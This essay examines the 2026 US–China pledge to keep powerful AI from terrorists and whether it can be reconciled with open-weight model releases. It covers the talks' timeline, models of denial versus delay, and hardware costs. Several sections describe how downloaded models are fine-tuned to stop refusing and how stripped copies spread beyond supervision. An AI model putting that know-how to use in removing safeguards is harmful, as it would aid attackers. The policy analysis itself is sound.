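# Open-weight AI models and the US–China pledge to keep AI from terrorists

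## Open-weight models and the US–China talks on non-state actors

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Companies in China, the United States and France release such models, and businesses, universities and hobbyists around the world build on them. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, which are people and groups not acting for any government. Here the term mostly means terrorists and criminals.

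The US–China pledge to keep AI from terrorists is hard to reconcile with the release of open-weight models, because a developer who publishes a model can't control who downloads it. Judging whether the pledge is credible requires knowing what the two governments promised, and the public record on that is less detailed than coverage of the May summit suggested.

### What a developer publishes

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a long calculation. It turns a text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. In the simplest kind of layer the arithmetic is

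y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, y the list going out, f a simple fixed function, and W and b tables of stored numbers. Those stored numbers, in all the layers together, are the model's weights. Any textbook has the formula. What the model can do depends almost entirely on the values in the tables.

Training finds the values. The developer's computers run the model over an enormous body of text, measure its errors with a single number L, and shift each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers L:

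w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η a small step size. Repeating this over trillions of words takes warehouses of specialised chips. The product is a file, and not an especially large one. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes apiece, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

An open-weight release normally consists of the weights file, a description of how the layers fit together, the table the model uses to split text into pieces, some short code for running it, and a licence. Developers usually keep back the training data and much of the training code. Open-weight models therefore differ from open-source software, whose source code programmers can read, correct and turn into a working program again. Weights are more like a finished program without its source. People can copy, run and alter them, but nobody can tell from them why the model answers as it does, or retrain the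 model from them alone. Officials and journalists tend to call both "open source", and in most writing about the US–China talks the phrase means open-weight. The difference matters much more to researchers than to attackers, who need the weights but can do without the training data.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. It uses the same update rule as the original training but starts from the finished weights, so it needs far less data and computing power. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records, while someone else might fine-tune one to stop refusing dangerous requests. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, in The Wire China (2026), cite research in which people with varying expertise and modest computing budgets improved open models and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and cyberattacks.

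The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells hosted access. Users send requests through a website or programming interface, the company's computers run the model, and users receive only the answer. The company can therefore put safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) around the model as well as inside it. It can monitor requests, close an account, or withdraw the model from everyone. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the American developer Anthropic released a model named Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government ordered it on 12 June to restrict foreign access, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from the public. The government later lifted its controls on Fable 5. No developer could have carried out such an order for weights that people had already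 downloaded. Hosted access to open-weight models is also available, and many customers prefer it because they don't need their own hardware, but a customer banned from the service can still download the weights.

### Who publishes weights

The main Chinese publishers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), and Z.ai (GLM), along with Xiaomi and Tencent. In the United States, OpenAI has published gpt-oss and Google has published the Gemma series, though both companies keep their strongest models closed. Mistral publishes open-weight models in France.

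Older writing on the subject is largely about Meta, whose Llama models were for some years the best-known downloadable models from an American company. Meta has since replaced Llama with Muse Spark, whose release Axios reported in April 2026. In August, according to the Hindustan Times, the company released an open-weight model named Muse Glimmer.

The supply of open-weight models has meanwhile shifted towards China. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Chinese models as almost all open. Loke and Casper report that 41 percent of the models people download from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models, come from Chinese companies, even though China blocks the site. The figure does not measure danger, because download counts do not show who uses a model or for what. It does show that an American limit on American releases would leave a large part of the supply untouched.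 A limit agreed by the US and China would cover most of the supply, but not models from the French company Mistral, since France is not part of these talks.

Neither the US nor China has so far treated open-weight releases mainly as a hazard. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them, and China built industrial policy on them, although it also drafted export restrictions in late 2026.

### Geneva, and two years of silence

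The two governments had been discussing AI on and off for two and a half years before Bessent's announcement. They agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks, and their delegations met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) counts that meeting, which had modest results, as the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and moved the conversation to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

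MacCarthy and Schonander attribute part of the failure to staffing, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Their account is partly right. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led its delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries, planning commission and internet regulator took part in support, so the Chinese side had some technical knowledge. Geopolitechs also says that Beijing seemed to treat the dialogue as another way to stabilize the overall relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, while Washington treated it as a matter of national security and technology.

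In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In MacCarthy and Schonander's reading, each side already thought this restraint wise for its own reasons, and they had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. Writing in September 2026 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

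A closed American model ended the silence between the US and China on AI. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems first. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* describes government officials alarmed that criminal or terrorist organisations might use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. This fear probably explains why the Treasury Secretary came to speak for the US on AI talks with China. His department was already working with the eleven largest US banks to patch their software.

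### The May statement

President Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. On 14 May, on the sidelines of the summit, Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

Later accounts of a US–China pledge on terrorists and AI, including MacCarthy and Schonander's, go back to that one sentence from a television interview. Bessent did not say what either government would do, which models he meant, or whether "get a hold of" meant stealing a model's weights, downloading them, or merely using the model through a website. In the same interview he talked about Mythos and the large gains he expected from Google and OpenAI, and he called the three companies involved "very good partners" of the government. "These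 models" therefore most naturally refers to the strongest closed American ones. The reported remarks do not mention open-weight models, which a terrorist can already obtain without asking anyone.

Open-weight models may have come up at the US–China summit. Loke and Casper cite American press reports that the agenda had three AI topics: unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. They add that nobody had officially confirmed this.

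Bessent's other remarks that day make a jointly written document seem unlikely. He said the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are in the lead", and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the arrangement and "then roll those out to the world".

China's confirmation came five days later and was much narrower. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments". He spoke of development, governance and the common welfare of the international community, but in Xinhua's text he does not mention a protocol, non-state actors or open models. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries worried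 about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, but that was the newspaper's description, not Guo's. Some Chinese specialists do share this worry. One scholar whose comments appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China listed the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the risks that cross borders. Beijing may well share the aim of preventing this, but its spokesman did not commit it to doing so.

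### A summer of delay

Bessent had suggested that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. Quartz (2026) reported that by late July the two sides had not agreed on the dates, place, participants or subjects. China expected to spend another month deciding which ministries to send. It wanted technical exchanges rather than political talks, the reverse of what the Americans remembered from Geneva.

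Meanwhile, outside experts disagreed over whether open models belonged on the agenda. Loke and Casper thought they were an unusually good place to start because anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so each government could check the other's claims about it without having to trust the other or enter its laboratories. They proposed a working group of technical and policy experts that might eventually write shared standards for high-risk open models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the two sides could compare methods for making open models safer but should not discuss whether to release them. They argued that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety, and that Washington would be asking for something it did not require of its own companies.

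The two proposals are more similar than they look, since both start with technical exchange. They differ over how Beijing would interpret a request to limit releases, and the Geneva experience favours MacCarthy and Schonander on that point. Their position is also the hardest to reconcile with Bessent's statement, because talks that exclude release policy would not address the most direct way for a non-state actor to get a capable model.

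### September: a channel for incidents

Domino Theory reported that by early September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had met the Chinese science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies. It also reported that Bessent would lead talks on AI safety in the middle of the month. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported that those talks produced a proposal for an alert system, which each government would use to warn the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

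At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). This is the closest any Chinese leader's public statement during these talks has come to Bessent's aim. The phrase covers a terrorist planning an attack with a downloaded model, but it also covers a fraudster using a hosted one and, in Beijing's view, might cover a foreign government. A few hours earlier, Trump had written on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice.

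The summit produced the year's first written texts in which both governments described the same arrangement on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording differs slightly. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council uses AI. The White House also promises the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the State Council says "in". Neither passage mentions non-state actors, open models or a protocol on best practices.

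Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to prompt a call, or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a line could still help in the case Bessent had described in May. If criminals used an AI model to attack a power grid, a quick call might keep the victim from blaming the other government. But the September arrangement deals with what happens after criminals have a model, while the May statement was about preventing them from getting one.

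### November: the speech and Shenzhen

On 10 November, a week before he left for China again, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He had also spoken of "best practices" in May, but as a way to keep models from non-state actors. The report mentions neither that purpose nor open models, though his prepared remarks may have covered both. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it is the developer's last chance to decide against releasing the weights. Bessent's reported remarks don't show whether he had this in mind.

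Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced American chips, and Beijing had objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. He also praised their joint work against drugs and online fraud, which are crimes of non-state actors, but in this account he did not connect them with AI.

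The American account emerged over the following day in interviews and a press conference. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". No details followed on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In reports of these remarks, neither man returned to the idea of a protocol on non-state actors.

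In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent warned of a rapid increase in foreign models, most of them Chinese, and said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes these remarks. He did not use the term "open-weight", but he almost certainly meant such models, since Chinese developers publish most of what they make. He offered no evidence for the claim in the quoted remarks, so it should carry little weight as a finding about attacks, though it is more useful as a sign of policy. He wanted American laboratories to stay ahead and supply the defences, and did not suggest asking Beijing to hold anything back. He seemed to assume that the wrong people already had the models, whereas in May he had wanted to stop them from getting them.

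Neither government appears to have published a protocol on non-state actors, or a draft of one, by late November 2026. Even the understanding on military decisions, the most definite result of the Shenzhen talks, did not appear in any written statement released afterward, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of 20 November, the White House had not issued its own account of the meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted. It is unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November took place as a working session of officials or became part of the presidents' conversation. No further step on AI had become public by late November. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists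 a set of tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

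## What it means to deny an AI capability to someone

Denying people a capability means preventing them from obtaining or using it. A promise to do so means little until those making it say who will be denied, what those people must not be able to do, and for how long. When Bessent spoke in May about keeping non-state actors from getting "a hold of these models", he specified only who would be denied.

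How long the obstacle lasts separates denial from delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the wait before an attacker gets an adequate model as random. The attacker has several routes, such as stealing the model, buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a foreign company to publish something comparable. Each route has a rate, which measures how likely it is to succeed in a given stretch of time, and the rates add up:

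λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

The chance that the attacker has the capability by time t is then

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ. Commey's baseline for a well-equipped attacker is λ = 0.95 per year, an average wait of just over a year. The number is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. Suppose a government closes routes that make up 0.45 of that total. The average wait rises to two years, and the chance that the attacker has the capability after two years falls from 85 percent to 63 percent. The government has gained time, but it hasn't denied the attacker anything. Denial over those two years would require P(2) to be close to zero, so every rate would have to be close to zero, and one good open route is enough to spoil it. When a developer publishes an adequate model, the wait ends at once for anyone with the hardware to run it.

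The same formula gives a more encouraging result when the attacker is weak. A group without money, hackers or contacts has a λ near zero until somebody publishes the model, so withholding it from them comes close to true denial. Commey notes that publication gives such opportunistic attackers nearly the whole benefit of the capability. Few terrorists have the means of a foreign intelligence service, so the argument that such a service would steal the model anyway is a fairly weak objection to a promise about terrorists.

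Governments can also reduce attacks without denying anyone a capability. They can threaten punishment, which is what Trump had in mind in September when he called the Department of Justice "our guardrail". But prosecutors usually act after someone has tried to do harm, and the threat deters only people who expect to be caught and mind the consequences. Governments can also improve defences so that an attacker who uses the model still fails, for example because a bank has already repaired the flaw. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from "a given level of diffusion". Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, count restrictions on access as one of several ways to reduce misuse, but expect them to become more necessary as models improve.

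Military writers use "denial" more loosely. In the tradition of Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), "deterrence by denial" means discouraging an attack by convincing the enemy that it will fail. Good software patches would count as denial in that sense, but here they count as defence, because the attacker still has the model.

### Weights, service or ability

Bessent's "these models" might refer to particular files, in which case the two governments would be promising that no terrorist will hold a copy of the weights of, say, Claude Mythos. This weights reading fits both the ordinary meaning of "get a hold of" and the interview, in which he was discussing the strongest closed American models. Keeping the promise would mainly require good security at a few companies, and Washington could pursue most of that without Beijing. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026)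 warns that company security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced state attackers. A state that stole a model would not necessarily pass it to terrorists, but the promise would then depend on how well that state guarded its copy, which both governments would be reluctant to discuss.

A terrorist can also use a model through a website without possessing a copy. A Reuters report carried by The Daily Signal paraphrased Bessent's aim as keeping bad actors "from exploiting the most powerful AI models", which is about use. On this service reading, the governments promise that companies running models will keep terrorists from using them. That requires identity checks, monitoring, and some way for a company in one country to learn whom a company in the other has banned. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a collection from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, proposes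 common guidelines on what models should refuse and an exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse them. Without common guidelines, he argues, attackers will practise "safety arbitrage" by going to whichever country's models refuse least. These measures could build on China's existing rules for public AI services, which, as Commey describes, impose duties on security assessment and incident handling.

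The ability reading is the most demanding. Here "these models" means any model this capable, whoever made it, and the promise is that terrorists will not get AI help from any source with, for example, breaking into a power grid's computers. Specialists discussing the two countries' shared interest often have something like this in mind. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, says that interest lies in preventing the release of models with "certain dangerous capabilities". Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the collection that Chan also contributed to, wants to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous "capabilities and enabling inputs".

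To keep such a promise, the governments would have to watch every route in Commey's sum. Besides theft and publication, these include distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities without copying its weights. The governments would also have to know which models have the capability. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a given model can do. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, contrasts this with arms control, where inspectors could count missiles and warheads with detectable signatures.

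Denying a capability also gets harder over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any moment, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The frontier stays expensive, so few organisations can reach it and governments can keep track of them, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year. Toner writes that often only a couple of years pass between a task needing a world-class computing cluster and the same task running on a laptop's gaming chip. Helping a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, so the number of people governments would have to watch keeps growing.

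Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for denial, but a poor one for AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner asks readers to imagine the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until inspectors had to investigate anyone with a large plot of land.

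Chinese experts who favour cooperation seem to recognise this difficulty. Zheng wants to restrict dangerous capabilities but also to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes". Qi Haotian, in the same collection, opposes broad limits on the spread of capability and would rather strengthen institutions and technical safeguards. These positions are consistent only if the list of forbidden abilities is very short. Even then, a model with a forbidden ability also has thousands of useful ones, and the developer publishes them all in the same file.

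### Five ways to get a model

Five cases show how much the readings differ. We assume that the weights promise covers the strongest closed models, the service promise covers companies offering those models to customers, and the published model in the last three cases has the ability the governments want to deny.

| What the group does | Promise about closed weights | Promise about hosted service | Promise about the ability |
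|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a closed model's weights | Broken | Kept | Broken, if the group can run them |
| Opens a hosted account under a false name | Kept | Broken | Broken, if safeguards fail |
| Downloads a published model | Kept | Kept | Broken, if the group can run it |
| Rents processors to run that model | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Uses a stranger's modified copy | Kept | Kept | Broken, if the group can run it |

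Theft of a model's weights breaks the weights promise. It doesn't technically break the service promise, but that promise offers little protection on its own, because the thieves can use the model without opening an account and the company can't monitor what they do with it.

If a terrorist group uses a model through a false account, the weights stay on the company's computers, and the company may notice a suspicious pattern of requests and close the account. The model may also refuse every dangerous request, so that the group has used it but gained nothing it wanted. Anyone drafting a promise about such services would have to decide whether it forbids any use by terrorists or only harmful use. A ban on any use is easier to state but much easier to break, because a careful impostor can look like any other customer.

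A terrorist group can download a published model from a public site just as a student or a hospital would, without theft or deception. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes that once a powerful model runs on local hardware, its provider can no longer detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check what the user is doing with it. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 also distinguishes between hosted and published models. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company assesses the two separately, and tests any model it intends to publish without its hosted service's safeguards, since those are not included with the weights. Washington and Beijing could extend their promise on weights to published models, but they would then be promising to keep from terrorists a file that its developer offers to everyone.

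A downloaded model may be too large for a terrorist group to run without renting processors. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Few terrorist groups own that much hardware. They might rent it, but the rental company can refuse them. A promise about hosted models doesn't cover these rentals unless the governments extend it, because the customer brings the model and the company supplies only the computing power.

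In Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, Bessent says it would make no sense to ban chip sales to China if Chinese firms could rent the same chips abroad. This argument for restricting rental applies equally to terrorists, but only for large models. Commey says the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. A group using a model of that size doesn't need to rent chips.

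A pledge to keep a model from terrorists may not cover modified copies of it. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a 2024 US government report on how users can alter open models and run them without the developer's knowledge or control. If a stranger fine-tunes a model to stop refusing and posts the result, a terrorist group can use it without having the skills to modify the model itself. The copy has different weights and probably a different name, so a pledge that listed models by name would miss it. A pledge based on capabilities would cover it, but somebody would have to find the copy and test it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes among its proposals models that run only on specified hardware and models that resist harmful fine-tuning. Either would help if it worked reliably and developers had built it in before publication.

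### The argument against the pledge

The case against a US–China pledge has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall published weights or supervise their use.
2. Published models have, or soon will have, abilities worth denying to terrorists.
3. Those abilities make a real difference to what terrorists can do.
4. Neither Washington nor Beijing will limit publication.
5. So a pledge by the two governments to deny terrorists those abilities is not credible.

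The conclusion follows only if the pledge is about abilities. All four premises could be true even if the governments had promised only to protect the weights of closed models. If a group then downloaded a Chinese model and planned an attack with it, while Claude Mythos stayed on Anthropic's computers, the governments would have kept their word. The same would be true if they had promised only to police hosted accounts. Critics who cite open releases as proof that the pledge is empty therefore assume that Bessent meant the ability. That is the most useful thing he could have meant, but it isn't the most natural reading of his words.

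The argument is strong against a promise about abilities, but it also assumes that terrorists can run the models they download. Kimi K3's hardware requirements cast some doubt on that for the largest models, though the option of renting processors or using smaller models removes much of the doubt.

If premise 2 or 3 is false, because published models have no dangerous abilities or their abilities add little to what terrorists can already do, the governments have less reason to make the pledge. They could promise to deny terrorists dangerous abilities and appear to succeed because there was little to deny. If premise 4 is false, the pledge becomes both useful and possible, at least for models that nobody has published yet.

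Premise 4 is also the one that events could most easily overturn, because it describes a policy. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the United States still placed no restrictions on open models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese publishers of open models, set out circumstances in which it would restrict the release of weights. DeepSeek can change this policy, and it binds no other developer, but it suggests that a leading Chinese developer can accept some limits without giving up open releases.

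### What a weaker pledge could promise

Even if all four premises hold, the governments could credibly promise to protect closed weights and keep terrorists off hosted services. As long as the most capable models are closed, this promise would cover the most dangerous models for a while. The pledge would be honest if the governments said plainly that it did not cover models people can download.

They could also promise to delay access. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a closed model reaches a dangerous ability and when a widely available model does. She argues that governments should use this time to strengthen defences. She supports modest efforts to extend it, but thinks that trying to deny access indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive.

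Commey's model gives a rough idea of what a delay buys. Suppose a developer gives a new model to selected defenders first and publishes it after a time τ. The delay has done its work if the defenders finish their repairs before the model is published and before the attacker finds another route. If defenders finish at a rate μ, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline λ of 0.95 and defenders who need six months on average (μ = 2), a six-month delay succeeds 52 percent of the time. A year's delay raises that to 64 percent, but no delay can raise it above 68 percent, because the attacker's other routes stay open. Faster defenders would help more than a longer delay. If they needed three months on average, a six-month delay would succeed about 74 percent of the time. These figures again rest on illustrative rates, and on the assumptions that the repairs work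 and that none of the chosen defenders leaks the AI model.

Premise 4 would still be an obstacle to a promise to make developers wait, although a government that refuses to ban publication might accept a delay of a few months. The two governments could avoid this obstacle by promising only to use the time it already takes downloadable models to catch up with closed ones, because that asks no developer to hold anything back. During that time, they could tell each other what the newest closed models can do and help hospitals, banks and power companies prepare. Toner warns that the time might be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

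## Why published weights cannot be recalled or supervised

The first premise of the argument against the pledge is that nobody can recall published weights or supervise their use. This is true of the capable models published so far, although the largest need hardware that few people own. Before publishing a model, developers can try to make up for the loss of control by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it or making its safeguards hard to remove. Experiments on small models suggest that leaving out dangerous knowledge works fairly well for biology. Nobody has yet publicly demonstrated a large model whose refusals survive a determined attempt to remove them.

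### What happens after an upload

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Adam Hadley's article on terrorist misuse of AI in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal from West Point. During the eleven days between, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model from everyone by shutting down its service. Forkast reports that the published file is about 1.56 terabytes. A file that size takes roughly three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, so any organisation with a good connection and enough disk space could have had a complete copy by the morning of 28 July.

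If Moonshot had then changed its mind, it could have deleted its own page on Hugging Face, but not the copies. People put such files on other sites, called mirrors, and on private disks, where nobody can count them. Loke and Casper, in The Wire China, call these channels decentralised and often unmonitorable, and say models keep spreading even where a government restricts a platform. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes release as "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

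Many copies soon differ from the original. Volunteers compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes its answers slightly worse but lets it run on cheaper machines. A site that searched for exact copies of a banned file would miss these compressed versions. Other people fine-tune the model, usually for harmless reasons. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so some of the less guarded copies in circulation were made by accident.

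Other copies are unsafe because someone deliberately removed their safeguards. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who run ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Removing the safeguards from a very large model may take a professional team, but once that team posts the modified model, all the other kinds of user can use it.

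Hosting firms also download weights and sell access to the models. They hold the account records and decide what to monitor, and the developer sees none of it. Hadley worries that a firm in a permissive country could offer a stripped copy of a very capable model to anyone with an account, because its customers would need neither skill nor hardware. He wants hosting firms to investigate customers who run stripped models on a large scale. That would restore some supervision, but only at the firms that agreed to do it.

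### Controls lost and controls kept

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Can ask users who they are | Cannot screen people who get copies elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Can look for suspicious requests | Sees nothing on other people's computers |
| Filters on questions and answers | Run on the developer's machines | Anyone running the model can switch them off |
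| Cutting off a user | Can close the account | The user keeps the file |
| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Takes one decision | Impossible once others have copies |

The loss of later fixes is worse for open-weight models than for ordinary software. People install security updates to a web browser because the flaws threaten them, but a flaw that makes an AI model useful to terrorists threatens other people, so a terrorist has good reason to keep the old version.

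A developer keeps some legal control over its published weights through the licence. Moonshot's description of its model *Kimi K3* says the weights come under the company's own licence, and many developers use such licences to forbid harmful uses. These restrictions can be hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that these are copyright licences, and that it is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's weights. It also cites an argument that licensees need not enforce the restrictions against people to whom they pass the model. Companies will probably comply anyway, because they could lose money in court. The threat of a lawsuit would not deter someone planning a mass murder, and the developer would have to identify that person before suing. The person may never see the terms, because people who upload modified copies don't reliably include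 them, as Tse and colleagues note.

Licences can still give a platform grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, with staff citing a section of the underlying project's licence. A platform could do the same to a copy that someone had tuned for weapons work. This would make the copy harder for casual searchers to find, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have it.

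Developers can also mark their weights so that investigators can recognise a copy, or compare an unknown model with known ones to work out what it was derived from. Tse and colleagues write that people can defeat both techniques with some effort. Even when the techniques work, they mostly help to identify a model after someone has misused it, so they do more to help punish misuse than to prevent it.

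A developer's most important control over an open-weight model comes before it uploads the weights. According to the framework it co-wrote, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could have stopped the release at any point before publishing the weights, but not after.

### How much hardware a published model needs

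To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. The amount follows from the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, and the number of bits that store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1.41 terabytes, which is barely enough for the weights alone.

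Ten processors are too few in practice. Thunder Compute, a cloud-computing vendor, says the model takes up 1.56 terabytes. The figure is probably this high because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use more bits. Holding the model therefore requires twelve processors, not counting the working memory for a long conversation. Data centres usually install these processors in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers, or sixteen processors in total. Thunder Compute adds that H200s can load the weights but must convert them while running, and that full speed requires newer chips. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors, presumably for a commercial service.

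K3's design reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory it needs. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses only 104 billion of its parameters, in 16 blocks chosen from 896. The next token may need different blocks, so all of them must be available. Someone without enough fast memory could keep the weights on an ordinary drive and load each block when the model needs it, but that means reading up to 52 gigabytes per token. At 7 gigabytes a second, a good speed for a consumer drive, a 2,000-token answer could take about four hours, and the reasoning K3 always writes out before answering would add to that. A patient person might get a reply to a single question this way, but the model would be too slow to run a cyberattack with thousands of steps.

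Renting is more practical. Prices differ between providers and change from month to month, so take $3 per processor-hour as an assumed round figure.

| Processors | Per hour | Per month of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (weights alone, on paper) | $30 | about $22,000 |
| 16 (two servers) | $48 | about $35,000 |
| 64 (Moonshot's recommendation) | $192 | about $140,000 |

Continuous use at these prices is too expensive for a lone attacker on an ordinary wage and for most small cells, but not for a criminal gang that lives off ransoms or a terrorist organisation with state backing. Almost anyone could afford short sessions, since five hours on sixteen processors would cost $240. Even at three times the assumed rate, money would be a smaller obstacle than the skill needed to set up a model across two servers and the rental firm's account checks. Those checks are one of the few points at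 which someone other than the attacker could still notice the activity.

Small models have no such checkpoint. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, more than any ordinary gaming card has. At 4 bits per parameter it needs 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card with room for working memory, so compression alone can allow a model that needed data-centre hardware to run on a home computer.

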